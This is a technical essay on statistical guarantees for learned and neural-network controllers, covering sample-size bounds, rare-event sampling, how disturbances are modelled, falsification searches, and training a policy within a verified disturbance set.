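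Hoeffding's inequality is loose because its margin is the same whatever the failure probability. The number of failures varies most from test to test when the controller fails half the time, so the margin has to be wide enough for that case. The number varies much less when failures are rare. A controller that fails in 5% of runs would complete 600 runs without a failure with probability 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, yet after 600 such runs the inequality supports only 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%.

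The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality has the same margin and a similar weakness. It limits the error at all score thresholds simultaneously, so the true share of runs below any threshold exceeds the observed share by at most √(ln(1/β) / (2N)). A bound on one quantile needs only one point of the distribution. With 5,000 runs and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.7 percentage points, so DKW gives no bound on the worst 1% of runs, while the binomial condition allows the 39th-lowest score as the bound.

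The DKW inequality remains useful for quantities that depend on the whole distribution or a whole tail. Vincent and colleagues use its error band to bound conditional value-at-risk and average cost. In their tests with 100 runs per bound, these bounds were somewhat loose, while those for quantiles and failure probabilities were tight.

Hoeffding's inequality also applies to averages, but its margin is then proportional to the range of possible values. GS and colleagues use the inequality to bound the average reward. For one controller that drives a simulated robot to a goal, the observed average over 10,000 runs was 21.72, and the lower limit on the true average was −278.27, a margin of about 300. The margin was the same for a four-legged robot, but it matters much less there because the average reward was 2,881. At their confidence level and sample size, a margin of 300 implies that they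 assumed a reward range of 20,000. If they could have shown that the goal-reaching reward varies by at most 100, the margin would have been 1.5.

For plain success rates, there is little reason to accept the wider intervals that Hoeffding's inequality gives. In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) train several agents in a shared environment, each with its own temporal specification, and test the resulting strategies on 1,000 new runs per training run. When the success rate was 1.000, their two-sided Hoeffding interval started at 0.957. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval for the same data starts at 0.996, which would have limited the failure rate to 0.4% instead of 4.3%. The difference is smaller for middling success rates. For an agent that succeeded in half its runs, Clopper–Pearson would shrink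 the margin only from 4.3 to about 3.1 percentage points.

### What recent verifications spend

The most demanding recent example is a controller for a chemical reactor. In *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers*, Xie, Krupa and Bemporad (2026) started from a conventional controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step, taking 193 milliseconds on average. They trained a small neural network that imitates this controller and runs in 0.06 milliseconds. The controller has to bring the concentration of a chemical to a target while keeping the concentration and the reactor's temperature within limits. It receives only a measurement of the concentration, with an error of at most 0.04.

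They chose ε = 10⁻⁴ and β = 10⁻⁶, which required at least 145,087 runs, and carried out 150,000. They scored each run on its limits and on a mathematical condition for stability, and no run violated either. In the convention used here, the lowest scores were 2.5 for the limits and 0.00002 for the stability condition. For each requirement separately, they could therefore state with 99.9999% confidence that at most one run in 10,000 scores below the lowest score observed.

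For a single score, the table above gives 138,149 runs. Xie and colleagues' minimum equals ln(2/β)/ε, which suggests that they divided β equally between their two scores. Using the smaller of the two scores as a single score would have given a stronger result with fewer runs. Two separate statements allow up to one run in 10,000 to violate the limits and another one in 10,000 to violate the stability condition, so together they guarantee only that 99.98% of runs meet both. The combined score would guarantee 99.99%, but it gives only one margin, in mixed units.

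Total computing time depends as much on the time per run as on the number of runs. Here each run began with 30 steps under the original, slow controller to bring the reactor to a realistic starting state. At 193 milliseconds per step, those steps alone would take a single processor about ten days for 150,000 runs.

GS and colleagues test learned controllers against a less demanding requirement, a failure rate of at most 5%. They trained controllers with four reinforcement learning algorithms on each of three simulated tasks and ran each of the 12 controllers 10,000 times in every setting. A run fails if the controller does not complete the task or if it exceeds a limit on unsafe behaviour. Both criteria are needed because a controller can avoid unsafe behaviour by ending the run early, or complete the task by ignoring safety. One controller for the four-legged robot failed the task in 1.5%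 of runs but broke the safety limit in 99.8%.

Without added noise, only two of the 12 controllers passed. Another, for a simulated car, failed in 4.60% of runs, which met the requirement, but GS and colleagues rejected it because its upper limit was 5.10%. Their overall confidence was 90%, but they had divided the permitted 10% chance of error among nine noise settings. Had they tested only one setting, the upper limit would have been about 4.9% and the controller would have passed. The rejection shows only that 10,000 runs were too few to establish compliance, and it provides little evidence about whether the controller complies.

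Vin and colleagues run fewer simulations by proving part of the result. In their first example, a car must brake before it hits the car in front. Its sensors have manufacturers' guarantees that hold only in certain conditions, such as clear air for the laser. Where the conditions hold, a computer-checked proof shows that the car estimates the distance accurately. The tool draws scenes at random, counts each scene covered by the proof as a success without simulating it, simulates the others, and computes the Clopper–Pearson limit from the combined results. The engineer must be able to tell from the starting scene alone whether the proof applies.

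For the car, the proof covered 35% of scenes. After eight hours of simulation, the guaranteed probability of keeping a safe distance was 94.59%, compared with 91.55% for testing alone, both at 99.8% confidence. In a second example, with a drone flying along a wall in wind, the proof covered 53% of scenes, and with eight hours of simulation the guarantee rose from 99.61% to 99.81% at 99.9% confidence. The second gain is about what the formula predicts. If only 47% of scenes need simulation, the same simulation time covers 2.1 times as many scenes, and the largest failure rate consistent with a test that has almost no failures falls by the same factor, from 0.39% to 0.19%. These guarantees assume that the manufacturers' figures are right, because the tool did not test the sensors under those conditions. Writing the car's proofs by hand took significant time, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding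 agent, wrote the drone's in a few minutes.

### Failure rates of one in a million

A machine that makes millions of runs may need a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ or less. Verifying that rate at 95% confidence requires 2,995,731 simulated runs without a failure. At ten seconds per simulation, that takes almost a year on one processor, or a little over eight hours on a thousand. If one run fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting, two techniques for studying rare events, can estimate such probabilities with far fewer runs.

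Importance sampling draws disturbances from a distribution that makes failures common, then corrects for the change. Suppose a run lasts 20 steps, each disturbance pushes the machine left or right with equal probability, and the run fails only if all 20 pushes go right. The failure probability is 0.5^20, or about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the engineer instead simulates pushes that go right with probability 0.9, about 12.2% of runs fail. The engineer weights each failed run by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one, which here is (0.5/0.9)^20, or 7.8 × 10⁻⁶. The sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs is 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ on average. With 1,000 runs, the typical error is 8.5% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about 145 million runs for the same accuracy.

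This example still has a finite-sample guarantee because every failed run has the same weight. The engineer can compute the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the share of failed runs and multiply it by that weight. For 122 failures in 1,000 runs, the limit on the share is about 14%, and the limit on the original failure probability is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence. If the weights differ, Hoeffding's inequality still gives a valid limit, provided the engineer knows the largest weight any failing run could have.

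That condition is hard to meet for a learned controller. Suppose that, unknown to the engineer, the controller in the example also fails when all 20 pushes go left. The true failure probability is twice as high, 1.9 × 10⁻⁶. Under the new distribution, 20 pushes to the left have a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so the engineer will practically never see them. The estimate stays near 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ with the same apparent accuracy, and the limit of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ is below the true probability. A valid limit would have to allow for the weight of the unseen failures, 5^20 or about 95 trillion, which would make it too loose to be useful.

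A better choice of distribution cannot remove this difficulty unless the engineer knows something about how the controller fails. If all possible runs are divided into a million groups that are equally likely under the original distribution, any new distribution must give at least one group a probability of at most one in a million, because the probabilities add up to one. If the controller fails on exactly the runs in that group, N runs from the new distribution miss every failure with probability at least (1−10⁻⁶)^N. To bring that below 5%, the engineer again needs three million runs. Importance sampling saves runs only when the engineer's beliefs about the likely failures are right, and those beliefs must be among the assumptions of a finite-sample guarantee.

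Multilevel splitting doesn't require guessing which disturbances are dangerous, but it does require a score that falls gradually as a run approaches failure. For a robot that must not hit an obstacle, the score might be the smallest distance so far. The engineer chooses a series of decreasing levels that ends at failure and starts, say, 1,000 runs. When a run reaches the first level, the simulator saves its state. It then starts 1,000 new runs from the saved states, with new random disturbances, and repeats the process for each later level. The estimated failure probability is the product of the fractions of runs that reached the next level at each stage. With six levels, each reached by a tenth of the runs, the product is 10⁻⁶. In the ideal case, where the runs at each level are independent, these 6,000 partial runs give a typical error of about 23%. Ordinary sampling would need about 18.5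 million runs to match that.

In practice, many runs at each level start from copies of the same few saved states. These runs share a history, so the Clopper–Pearson limit, which assumes independent runs, does not apply. If the runs instead started from independent draws of the states in which the machine first reaches that level, a finite-sample guarantee would be easy. The engineer could compute a Clopper–Pearson limit for each of the six levels, using a sixth of the allowed β for each, and multiply the limits. With 100 of 1,000 runs reaching each level, this would bound the failure probability at about 4 × 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence.

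The splitting estimate is still correct on average if the levels are fixed in advance, and so is the importance sampling estimate if the new distribution can produce every possible failure. An estimate that is never negative and is correct on average can exceed 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time, so the engineer can be 95% confident that the true failure probability is at least a twentieth of the estimate. This lower limit can show that a controller is unsafe. Showing that it is safe requires an upper limit, and being correct on average doesn't provide one, because an estimate can be far too low in nearly every test and enormous in a few.

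Splitting also has practical limits. The simulator must be able to save and restore a run partway through. If only the starting state is random, new runs from a saved state repeat the old one, so the engineer has to vary the starting states instead. Controllers that fail without warning are a harder problem. If a neural network gives a wildly wrong command in some small region of states, the runs that have come closest to an obstacle may be no more likely than others to enter that region, in which case restarting them has no advantage.

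Proving that some starting scenes are safe can reduce the number of simulations needed for the same upper limit on the failure probability. Suppose a proof like that of Vin and colleagues covers 99% of starting scenes. The engineer draws 2,995,731 scenes, which takes little computation, and simulates only the 30,000 or so that the proof does not cover. If none of them fails, the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence. At ten seconds per simulation, this takes about three and a half days on one processor.

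## What randomly drawn bounded disturbances cover and what they miss

A bound such as |ξ| ≤ 0.1 defines the set of values that a disturbance can take. It doesn't specify how often each value occurs or whether successive disturbances tend to push in the same direction. The guarantee from N sampled runs depends on both, because it refers to a probability distribution on the set. Two engineers can therefore sample correctly from the same set and reach opposite conclusions about the same controller. Bai and colleagues point out that the failure probability is zero if the distribution avoids every failing point and one if it contains only failing points. They call this probability "meaningless" unless the engineer has a reason for choosing the distribution.

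### Constant and independent pushes in the toy system

In the toy system, the controller moves x 2% closer to zero at each step, the disturbance adds at most 0.1 in either direction, and a run fails if |x| exceeds 2.5 within 200 steps. Suppose the disturbance equals 0.1 at every step. Starting from zero, the state is

x(k) = 5·(1 − 0.98^k),

which tends to 5. It passes 2.5 when 0.98^k falls below one half, at step 35.

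Now suppose the engineer draws each disturbance independently and uniformly from [−0.1, 0.1]. The state is a weighted sum of all past disturbances:

x(k) = ξ(k−1) + 0.98·ξ(k−2) + 0.98²·ξ(k−3) + …

Each draw has a variance of 0.1²/3, or about 0.00333. The variances of independent terms add up, each multiplied by the square of its weight, so the variance of x(k) is at most

0.00333 / (1 − 0.98²) = 0.0842.

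The standard deviation is therefore at most 0.29, and the limit of 2.5 is 8.6 standard deviations away.

Turning this into a probability doesn't require x to follow a normal distribution. It is enough that each draw is sub-Gaussian, which means that for some σ² the average of exp(λξ) is at most exp(λ²σ²/2) for every number λ. For a uniform draw centred on zero, this holds with σ² equal to the variance. Weighted sums of independent draws inherit the property, so

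P[x(k) > 2.5] ≤ exp(−2.5² / (2 × 0.0842)) ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁷.

Allowing for both directions and all 200 steps multiplies this by 400, so a run fails with probability at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Seeing one failure would take at least 33 trillion runs on average. At ten seconds per run, that would take a thousand processors more than 10,000 years. An engineer who ran three million trajectories without a failure could correctly state that at most one run in a million fails, but would have no warning about a motor that always delivers 0.1 too much.

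The difference arises because independent disturbances largely cancel. The sum of n independent pushes is typically about √n times as large as one push, while n equal pushes add up to n times one push. The toy controller gradually corrects for old pushes, so only about the last 50 matter. A constant push of 0.1 builds up to 50 × 0.1 = 5, which is 17 times the standard deviation under independent draws. The gap is wider for a controller that corrects more slowly, because more pushes accumulate.

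Independent draws are a reasonable model of electronic noise that changes at random from one step to the next, but a poor model of a miscalibrated motor, a sloping floor, a gust that lasts several seconds, or an opponent (possibly a trained policy) that pushes at the worst moment.

The result also depends on the simulator's time step. If the engineer simulates the same motion in steps a tenth as long, the controller removes 0.2% of x per step and the disturbance adds at most 0.01. A constant disturbance of 0.01 still drives x towards 0.01/0.002 = 5. But the standard deviation under independent draws falls from 0.29 to 0.09, because ten times as many draws partly cancel each other over the same period. The controller now looks much safer, although neither it nor the range of possible forces has changed.

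Sampling can also miss part of the disturbance set when a single disturbance is enough to cause a failure. In *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) study a system with two state variables and a disturbance that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1, cut off at ±0.7, or seven standard deviations. Some disturbances within these bounds push the state out of the safe region, which rules out a worst-case proof. Yet when they simulated one step from a million random states, with a thousand random disturbances for each, all one billion resulting states were safe.

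### Other ways to draw the disturbances

To test for a constant bias, an engineer can draw one disturbance per run and apply it at all 200 steps. In the toy system, any constant disturbance larger than 0.051 in magnitude violates the specification within those steps, so 49% of runs fail. When the disturbances are drawn independently at each step, the failure probability is less than 10⁻¹³. The disturbance at each step is uniform on [−0.1, 0.1] in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the dependence between steps.

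If a controller passed such a test, the engineer could state that at most a fraction ε of the possible biases cause a failure. The test suits quantities that are unknown but fixed during a run. *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (Lew, Janson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that floats across a table and steers with gas thrusters. Its mass can be from 10 to 18 kg, and the table's tilt exerts a constant force of up to 0.015 newtons along each axis. The robot reached its goal safely when the planner allowed for the full ranges of mass and force, but hit an obstacle when the planner assumed a mass of 14 kg and a level table.

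Gusts lie between these two cases. The table below shows what happens in the toy system if the engineer draws a new uniform disturbance only every few steps and holds it constant in between.

| Steps between draws | Standard deviation of x at step 200 | Distance to the limit, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 1.29 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 2.84 | 0.9 |

When gusts last 20 steps, roughly one run in twenty is outside the limit at step 200 alone, so a few dozen runs would usually reveal the problem. If a controller passes, the guarantee applies to gusts of that length, and the engineer needs measurements or experience to choose the length.

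Another option is to draw only extreme values. If each disturbance is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, its variance is three times that of a uniform draw. The same calculation then bounds the failure probability at 0.17%, which is much higher than before, but the pushes still mostly cancel. Holding the disturbance constant at an extreme value is far better at finding failures, since the run with +0.1 throughout and the run with −0.1 throughout both fail.

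For the toy system, those two runs give the worst case. Every past disturbance enters x with a positive weight, so no other sequence can push the state further. The same is not guaranteed for a neural network controller. The most damaging sequence may alternate in step with the machine's own oscillation and amplify it, or it may use values from the middle of the set.

An engineer can also mix several kinds of disturbance by choosing one at random for each run. If a tenth of the runs have a constant push and at most a fraction ε of all runs fail, then at most a fraction 10ε of those with a constant push fail. The guarantee for each kind gets weaker as its share of the runs shrinks.

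### In what sense the uniform distribution is a worst case

Engineers often draw disturbances uniformly because they have no better information. Some theorems support this choice. Bai and colleagues report one that Barmish and Lagoa published in 1997, which compares all distributions that meet these conditions:

- the uncertain quantities are independent;
- each has a probability density on a fixed interval centred on zero;
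- each density is symmetric and never rises with distance from zero.

(The report of the theorem has "nondecreasing" densities, apparently a misprint, since densities that pile up near ±0.1 would make failures more likely than uniform draws do.) The theorem also requires the set of acceptable values to be convex and centrally symmetric, where central symmetry means that if a point is acceptable, so is its negative. Under these conditions, the uniform distribution gives the lowest probability of an acceptable outcome.

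The theorem applies to the toy system because any weighted average of two safe disturbance sequences is safe, and so is any safe sequence with all its signs reversed. The failure probability therefore stays below 10⁻¹³ even if the engineer wrongly assumed a uniform distribution and each draw actually follows a triangular one, or a normal one cut off at ±0.1. But the theorem compares only distributions whose draws are independent, so it gives no guarantee when successive draws depend on each other, as they do under a constant push.

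For most controllers, the acceptable set is neither convex nor symmetric, but Bai and colleagues prove two results that don't require convexity or symmetry. Suppose the engineer knows what share of the disturbance set leads to failure, but not where the failing part lies. The uniform distribution gives that part a probability equal to its share wherever it lies, while any non-uniform distribution could give it a larger one.

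This makes the uniform distribution a fair way to measure volume. In the toy system, the failing sequences fill less than 10⁻¹³ of the 200-dimensional box of possible sequences. But the volume of the persistent pushes is unrelated to how often a real motor is miscalibrated.

The other result applies when searching for the true worst case while knowing only a limit on how fast the score can change. Uniform sampling then needs the fewest samples to guarantee coming within a given distance of the worst score. That number still grows exponentially with the number of uncertain quantities, and a run of the toy system has 200 of them.

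### Starting states that almost always fail

The starting state is usually random as well, and the basic guarantee applies to the failure rate over starting states and disturbances together. That rate can be the same whether every starting state fails occasionally or a few always fail.

A bound ε on the failure probability pooled over all starts limits the share of starts that can fail often. If a share s of the starts each fail with probability above a, they contribute more than s·a to the pooled probability. Since the total is at most ε, s must be below ε/a, which is Markov's inequality. For ε = 0.01, at most 2% of starts can fail more than half the time, and at most 10% can fail more than a tenth of the time.

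Wu and colleagues use this argument to obtain a nested guarantee, which treats states and disturbances separately. With confidence 1−β, for at least a fraction 1−α₁ of starting states, a random disturbance causes a failure with probability at most α₂. To establish this, it is enough to show that the pooled failure probability is at most α₁·α₂. For whole runs with α₁ = α₂ = 0.05, the pooled limit is 0.0025, which takes 1,197 runs without a failure to establish at 95% confidence.

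The engineer could instead repeat each start with several independent disturbance sequences. Suppose more than a share α₁ of starts have a failure rate above α₂. A randomly chosen start is then one of these with probability above α₁, and at least one of its M runs fails with probability above 1 − (1−α₂)^M. If no run fails, the number of starts needed is therefore

N ≥ log β / log(1 − α₁·(1 − (1−α₂)^M)).

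| Runs per start | Starts | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,197 | 1,197 |
| 10 | 148 | 1,480 |
| 59 | 62 | 3,658 |

Repeating starts reduces the number of different starts but increases the total number of runs. This is worthwhile if setting up a new start takes a lot of work, for example when a technician has to reposition a real robot.

An example from Wu and colleagues shows the same trade-off. With 1,000 states and one disturbance for each, they could guarantee that at least 80% of states stay safe at the next step with probability at least 0.80. Using ten disturbances per state raised that probability to 0.96 but took ten times as many simulated steps. By their formula, spending the same number of steps on 10,000 different states, with one disturbance each, would have raised it to about 0.98.

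The barrier certificate method covers one step at a time. It searches for a function h of the state, called a barrier certificate, that is non-negative inside the safe region and negative outside it. If h after each step is at least some fixed positive fraction of its value before the step, a state inside the region stays inside. The method fits the coefficients of h to sampled steps. Because these coefficients are decision variables, the method needs more samples than a test of a fixed controller.

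Wu and colleagues propose applying the one-step guarantee at every step of a run. This needs care because the guarantee allows 5% of the safe region to be bad, and a closed loop may steer the machine into that part. They acknowledge that this approach does not ensure safety for every trajectory.

*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) shows that if each step from any safe state succeeds with probability at least 1−δ, then H steps succeed with probability at least (1−δ)^H. For a 99% guarantee over 200 steps, each step must succeed with probability of about 99.995%. At 95% per step, the 200-step guarantee is only 0.0035%. The multiplication also requires a new, independent disturbance at each step, so it does not cover a disturbance that persists across steps. Scoring whole trajectories avoids the multiplication because each score already reflects all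 200 steps.

### Searching for a disturbance that causes failure

Engineers can search for a disturbance sequence that makes the controller fail instead of waiting for random sampling to produce one. This is called falsification. The search changes the disturbances to push the robustness score below zero. A single failing run with disturbances from the set disproves the claim that the controller handles every disturbance in it, however the run was found. But runs selected by a search are not independent draws from the sampling distribution, so they cannot count towards N.

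Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, use a statistical model called a Gaussian process to choose which disturbance to simulate next. The model predicts the score for every untested disturbance and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. They subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from each prediction to get a pessimistic estimate, simulate the disturbance with the lowest estimate, and update the model with the result.

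Gaussian processes work best for smooth functions, but the score of a compound specification has kinks where it switches from one part's score to another's. Ghosh and colleagues therefore model each elementary condition separately, then combine the estimates. They tested this on a simple one-input function with a kink, starting from 15 different sets of initial samples. The search settled on the minimum after about five steps every time with separate models, but with a single model it took more than 35 steps and failed to find the minimum in five of the 15 cases.

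In one experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, a car travelling at 3 m/s must stop before an obstacle 5 m away. At each of 100 steps, a faulty sensor may report the obstacle anywhere between 4.5 and 5.5 m away. They gave random testing and the search 250 runs each and repeated the comparison ten times. Random testing found fewer collisions on average, and its worst collisions took the car an average of 0.7 cm past the obstacle's position, compared with 1.4 cm for the search.

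The difference was larger for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. For a simulated arm that reaches for a target, in three of ten repetitions, 200 random runs produced no failures, while the search consistently found more failures than random testing. This is consistent with a sampled guarantee, because 200 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is at most 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

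The search can also show, with confidence 1−δ, that the controller meets the specification for every disturbance in the set, provided the pessimistic estimate is above zero for all of them. This is a much stronger conclusion than a bound on the failure rate, but it requires a known bound on how irregular each condition can be as a function of the disturbance. The simulated runs cannot confirm that bound, because a controller that misbehaves only in one small region may violate it without affecting any of the simulated scores. A failure found by the search is more reliable evidence than a search that finds none, because it does not depend on this assumption.

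### Covering the whole set

Lew and colleagues make a simpler smoothness assumption. They suppose that moving the input by some distance moves the outcome by at most L times that distance, where L is the Lipschitz constant. Their method, ε-RandUP, simulates the system from M random inputs and draws the smallest convex shape around the resulting states. It then expands this shape by a margin. (The ε in the name is this margin, a distance, and has nothing to do with the quantile level.)

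For a margin r, the expanded shape contains every reachable state if each point on the boundary of the input set has a sample within a distance of r/L. This assumes that the outermost outcomes come from the boundary of the input set. To find the number of samples, one covers the boundary with D balls of radius r/(2L). If a sample lands in any given ball with probability at least p, the chance that some ball remains empty is at most

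D·(1−p)^M.

The neural network example from Lew and colleagues has no disturbance, and its input is a starting state with two components. With L = 1 and a margin of 0.02, they need 1,400 samples for 99.99% confidence. For instance, 100 balls of radius 0.01 can cover a boundary of length 2, and each sample hits a given ball with probability 1%. The chance that at least one ball gets no sample is then at most 100 × 0.99^1400, or about 0.00008.

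The number of balls grows exponentially with the number of uncertain quantities. In the toy system with a new disturbance at each of 200 steps, splitting each disturbance's range in half already gives 2^200 combinations, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Constant pushes take far fewer runs to cover. Changing a constant push by 0.002 changes x by less than 0.1 at every step. If the engineer divides the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 into 50 equal parts and simulates the midpoint of each, the 50 runs show the effect of every constant push on x to within 0.1.

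Coverage also depends on knowing an upper bound on L. Lew and colleagues point out that without such a bound, one can construct problems that need arbitrarily many samples. Existing tools can compute the bound for networks of moderate size. For more complex models, the method still runs, but without a finite-sample guarantee.

### The case for accepting some risk

Supporters of probabilistic methods reply that a worst-case guarantee carries risk too, because someone has to choose the set it covers. *Risk Analysis in Robust Control* (Chen, Aravena and Zhou, 2007) compares two controllers for a simple system with two uncertain constants. Each constant follows a normal distribution, and a box around their average values contains 91% of the cases. Controller A keeps the system stable everywhere in the box, while Controller B fails in 0.02% of it, so a worst-case designer would reject B.

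When Chen and colleagues included cases outside the box, controller A had a 2.3% probability of being unstable, 112 times that of controller B. This is because A fails whenever one of the constants reaches 10, and the box only includes values up to 7. B can tolerate much larger values of that constant if the other constant is also large enough. In another example, the box contained 99% of cases, and the worst-case controller was about 22,000 times as likely to be unstable as the other controller.

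These examples show that an engineer who relies on a proof for a set can choose the more dangerous controller if the set leaves out cases that matter. But Chen and colleagues could calculate the risks only because they had specified the true distribution. An engineer who samples from the wrong distribution can be misled at least as badly, as the toy system shows. The uncertain quantities in the examples are also constants, which cannot cancel over time. The examples therefore support random sampling of unknown constants, but they do not show that independent draws at every step can safely replace a persistent disturbance.

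They also make the familiar argument that worst-case design is often intractable or too conservative. Mestres and colleagues likewise consider known disturbance bounds uncommon in practice. For example, the error in a robot's estimate of its own position may have no fixed upper limit. If the disturbance is unbounded, no controller can keep the state in a bounded safe region forever, so the best available guarantee is a probability of staying there for a limited time.

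How hard it is to get a worst-case guarantee depends on the machine. In the toy system, the controller only has to move x 4% closer to zero at each step instead of 2%. The state then stays within 0.1/0.04 = 2.5 of zero under every sequence of disturbances. Current tools may be unable to compute such a bound for a walking robot with a large neural network. The engineer can still test the robot with constant pushes and gusts as well as independent noise, and search for failures alongside the random test.

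## Training a policy inside a verified disturbance set

If a controller still meets its specification when an engineer adds random disturbances to its commands, then its commands do not have to be exact. Krasowski and colleagues use this freedom for learning. They start from a controller that is safe but slow and find a set E of disturbances that it tolerates. A learned policy then chooses the disturbances, with the aim of reaching the goal sooner. (In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that picks an action in each state.)

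This method is meant to separate safety from performance, because training can trade one for the other when a single reward combines them. Here the reward measures only performance, and safety depends on the limits placed on the policy and on a final test.

### The three steps

The first step verifies the safe controller u with noise from E added to its commands. The controller passes if the lowest of N scores is zero or more.

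The second step trains the policy. In state x, it may choose only from the commands

A(x) = { u(x) + e : e in E }.

If the safe controller commands 0.1 m/s and E allows corrections of ±0.002 m/s, the policy can choose any speed from 0.098 to 0.102 m/s.

The third step holds the trained policy fixed and verifies it on N fresh trajectories. The policy is deterministic, and Krasowski and colleagues add no noise at this stage, so only the starting states are random. The final guarantee therefore applies to a robot that executes the policy's commands exactly. To allow for imprecise motors, an engineer would have to add noise to the policy's corrections. The sum can fall outside E, where the first step tested nothing.

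### Enlarging the set

A larger E gives the policy more room to improve on the safe controller. Krasowski and colleagues propose an algorithm that enlarges E until verification fails. It needs an initial set and a growth fraction Δ for each component of the command.

1. Verify the safe controller with noise from the initial set. If the lowest score is negative, start again with a smaller set.
2. On the ith enlargement, multiply the initial range of each component by 1 + i·Δ.
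3. Verify the safe controller with noise from the enlarged set. If the lowest score is zero or more, go back to step 2.
4. At the first failure, return the last set that passed.

In the experiment, the command consists of a speed and a turning rate. The initial set was ±0.0002 m/s and ±0.005 rad/s, with growth fractions of 10 and 1. The first enlargement multiplies these ranges by 11 and 2, giving ±0.0022 m/s and ±0.01 rad/s, which rounds to the reported final set of ±0.002 m/s and ±0.01 rad/s. The second enlargement, to ±0.0042 m/s and ±0.015 rad/s, presumably failed.

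The specification probably explains why. During an evasion, the robot must turn in a prescribed direction and then hold its heading. Noise makes a turning rate of exactly zero impossible, so under the specification, any rate up to 0.01 rad/s counts as holding the heading. If the safe controller commands no turning at this point, noise of up to ±0.015 rad/s exceeds the tolerance in the wrong direction at one step in six. When the robot has to hold its heading for 25 steps, 99% of runs then fail. The limit on E therefore seems to reflect this tolerance more than the controller's robustness.

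The algorithm also enlarges every component at once, so the turning rate stopped the speed range from growing even though the specification sets no limit on speed. Enlarging one component at a time would avoid this. The repeated tests may weaken the confidence in E, but this matters little for the final guarantee because the third step runs a new test on the trained policy.

### The evasion task

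The robot drives towards a goal while one obstacle moves through the arena without reacting to the robot. At each step of 0.033 seconds, the specification extrapolates both paths in a straight line at the current speed. If the obstacle is ahead and the two would come within 0.4 m of each other in the next second, the robot must evade. It has to turn right in two of the four arrangements of robot and obstacle, and left in the other two. It turns at up to 1.5 rad/s until it is perpendicular to the line from start to goal, and then drives on. Krasowski and colleagues compare this to ships, which have to evade in particular ways so that other ships can predict their movements. A run lasts at most 300 steps, or about ten seconds.

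One part of the hand-built safe controller chooses waypoints that avoid a collision or lead back to the direct path, and another part steers towards the waypoints.

They trained the policy for a million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward at each step measures how much closer the robot is to the goal than it would have been if it had followed the safe controller for that step. There is no penalty for breaking the specification. The total reward per run rose above zero after about 50,000 steps, so the policy was by then making faster progress than the safe controller.

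| Controller | Lowest of 50 scores | Mean of 200 scores | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe controller with noise from E | 0.276 | – | – |
| Safe controller alone | 0.276 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| Trained policy | 0.221 | 0.78 | 0.32 |

With N = 50 and ε = 0.05, at least 95% of the trained policy's runs score 0.221 or better, with 92.3% confidence.

The safe controller's lowest score is the same with and without noise. This would be a strange coincidence if the two tests used different starting states, but it is expected if they used the same ones, because noise this small typically changes the distance travelled in a full run by less than a millimetre.

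Krasowski and colleagues also ran both controllers on physical robots in the Robotarium. The computation ran easily in real time, since each step requires only evaluating the safe controller and a small network. They show two runs of the trained policy, which scored 0.114 and 1.62, and two of the safe controller, which scored 0.089 and 1.21.

### Why 0.276 is not a safety margin

A run that breaks the specification at any point scores −1. Any other run scores

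max(1 − (final distance to goal) / (initial distance to goal), 0) + (1 − K/300),

where K is the number of steps it took. (The published formula also sums this over all steps, but the reported scores only fit a single evaluation at the end.) A robot that reaches the goal after 150 steps scores 1.5. One that has covered 27.6% of the distance when time runs out scores 0.276. Krasowski and colleagues give this as the main reason for low scores: the robot had to evade, and the run ended before it could return to its path and reach the goal.

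So a positive score measures progress, not how narrowly the robot met the specification. Every violation scores −1, whether the robot turned slightly too fast or drove into the obstacle. The guarantee is still valid, but all the test shows about safety is that none of the 50 runs broke the specification, which gives 92.3% confidence that at most 5% of runs do. The score fell from 0.276 to 0.221 because the trained policy's slowest run made less progress, which doesn't indicate that the policy is less safe.

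The specification requires an evasive manoeuvre but sets no minimum distance, so a robot that performs the manoeuvre and still gets hit has satisfied it.

The physical runs that scored 0.114 and 0.089 fall below the bounds of 0.221 and 0.276 but do not contradict them, because the guarantee allows up to 5% of runs to score lower. On average, about one new run in 51 scores below the lowest of 50, so about four of 200 further runs should do so. These two runs were also on real robots, whereas the bounds apply to simulated runs from random starting states. Both scores are positive, so both runs met the specification.

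If the 200 starting states for each controller were drawn separately, the difference of 0.02 between the means is weak evidence that the policy improved performance. The difference has a standard error of about 0.034, and chance alone would produce a difference of at least 0.02 in either direction more than half the time. The training reward is better evidence, because it compares the two controllers from the same state at every step.

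A set this small could not have allowed much improvement. A robot that covers 1 m in ten seconds drives at 0.1 m/s, so a correction of 0.002 m/s changes its speed by 2%. Driving 2% faster for the whole run raises the score by at most about 0.02. The turning correction, 0.01 rad/s, is less than 1% of the turn rate allowed during an evasion.

### Why noise cannot stand in for a policy

During training, the policy's corrections moved outwards until most of them were close to the boundary of E. The reward makes this likely because, within such a small set, progress towards the goal changes almost linearly with the correction, and a linear function on a rectangle is largest at a corner. For example, if extra speed increases progress, the policy does best by adding as much speed as E allows.

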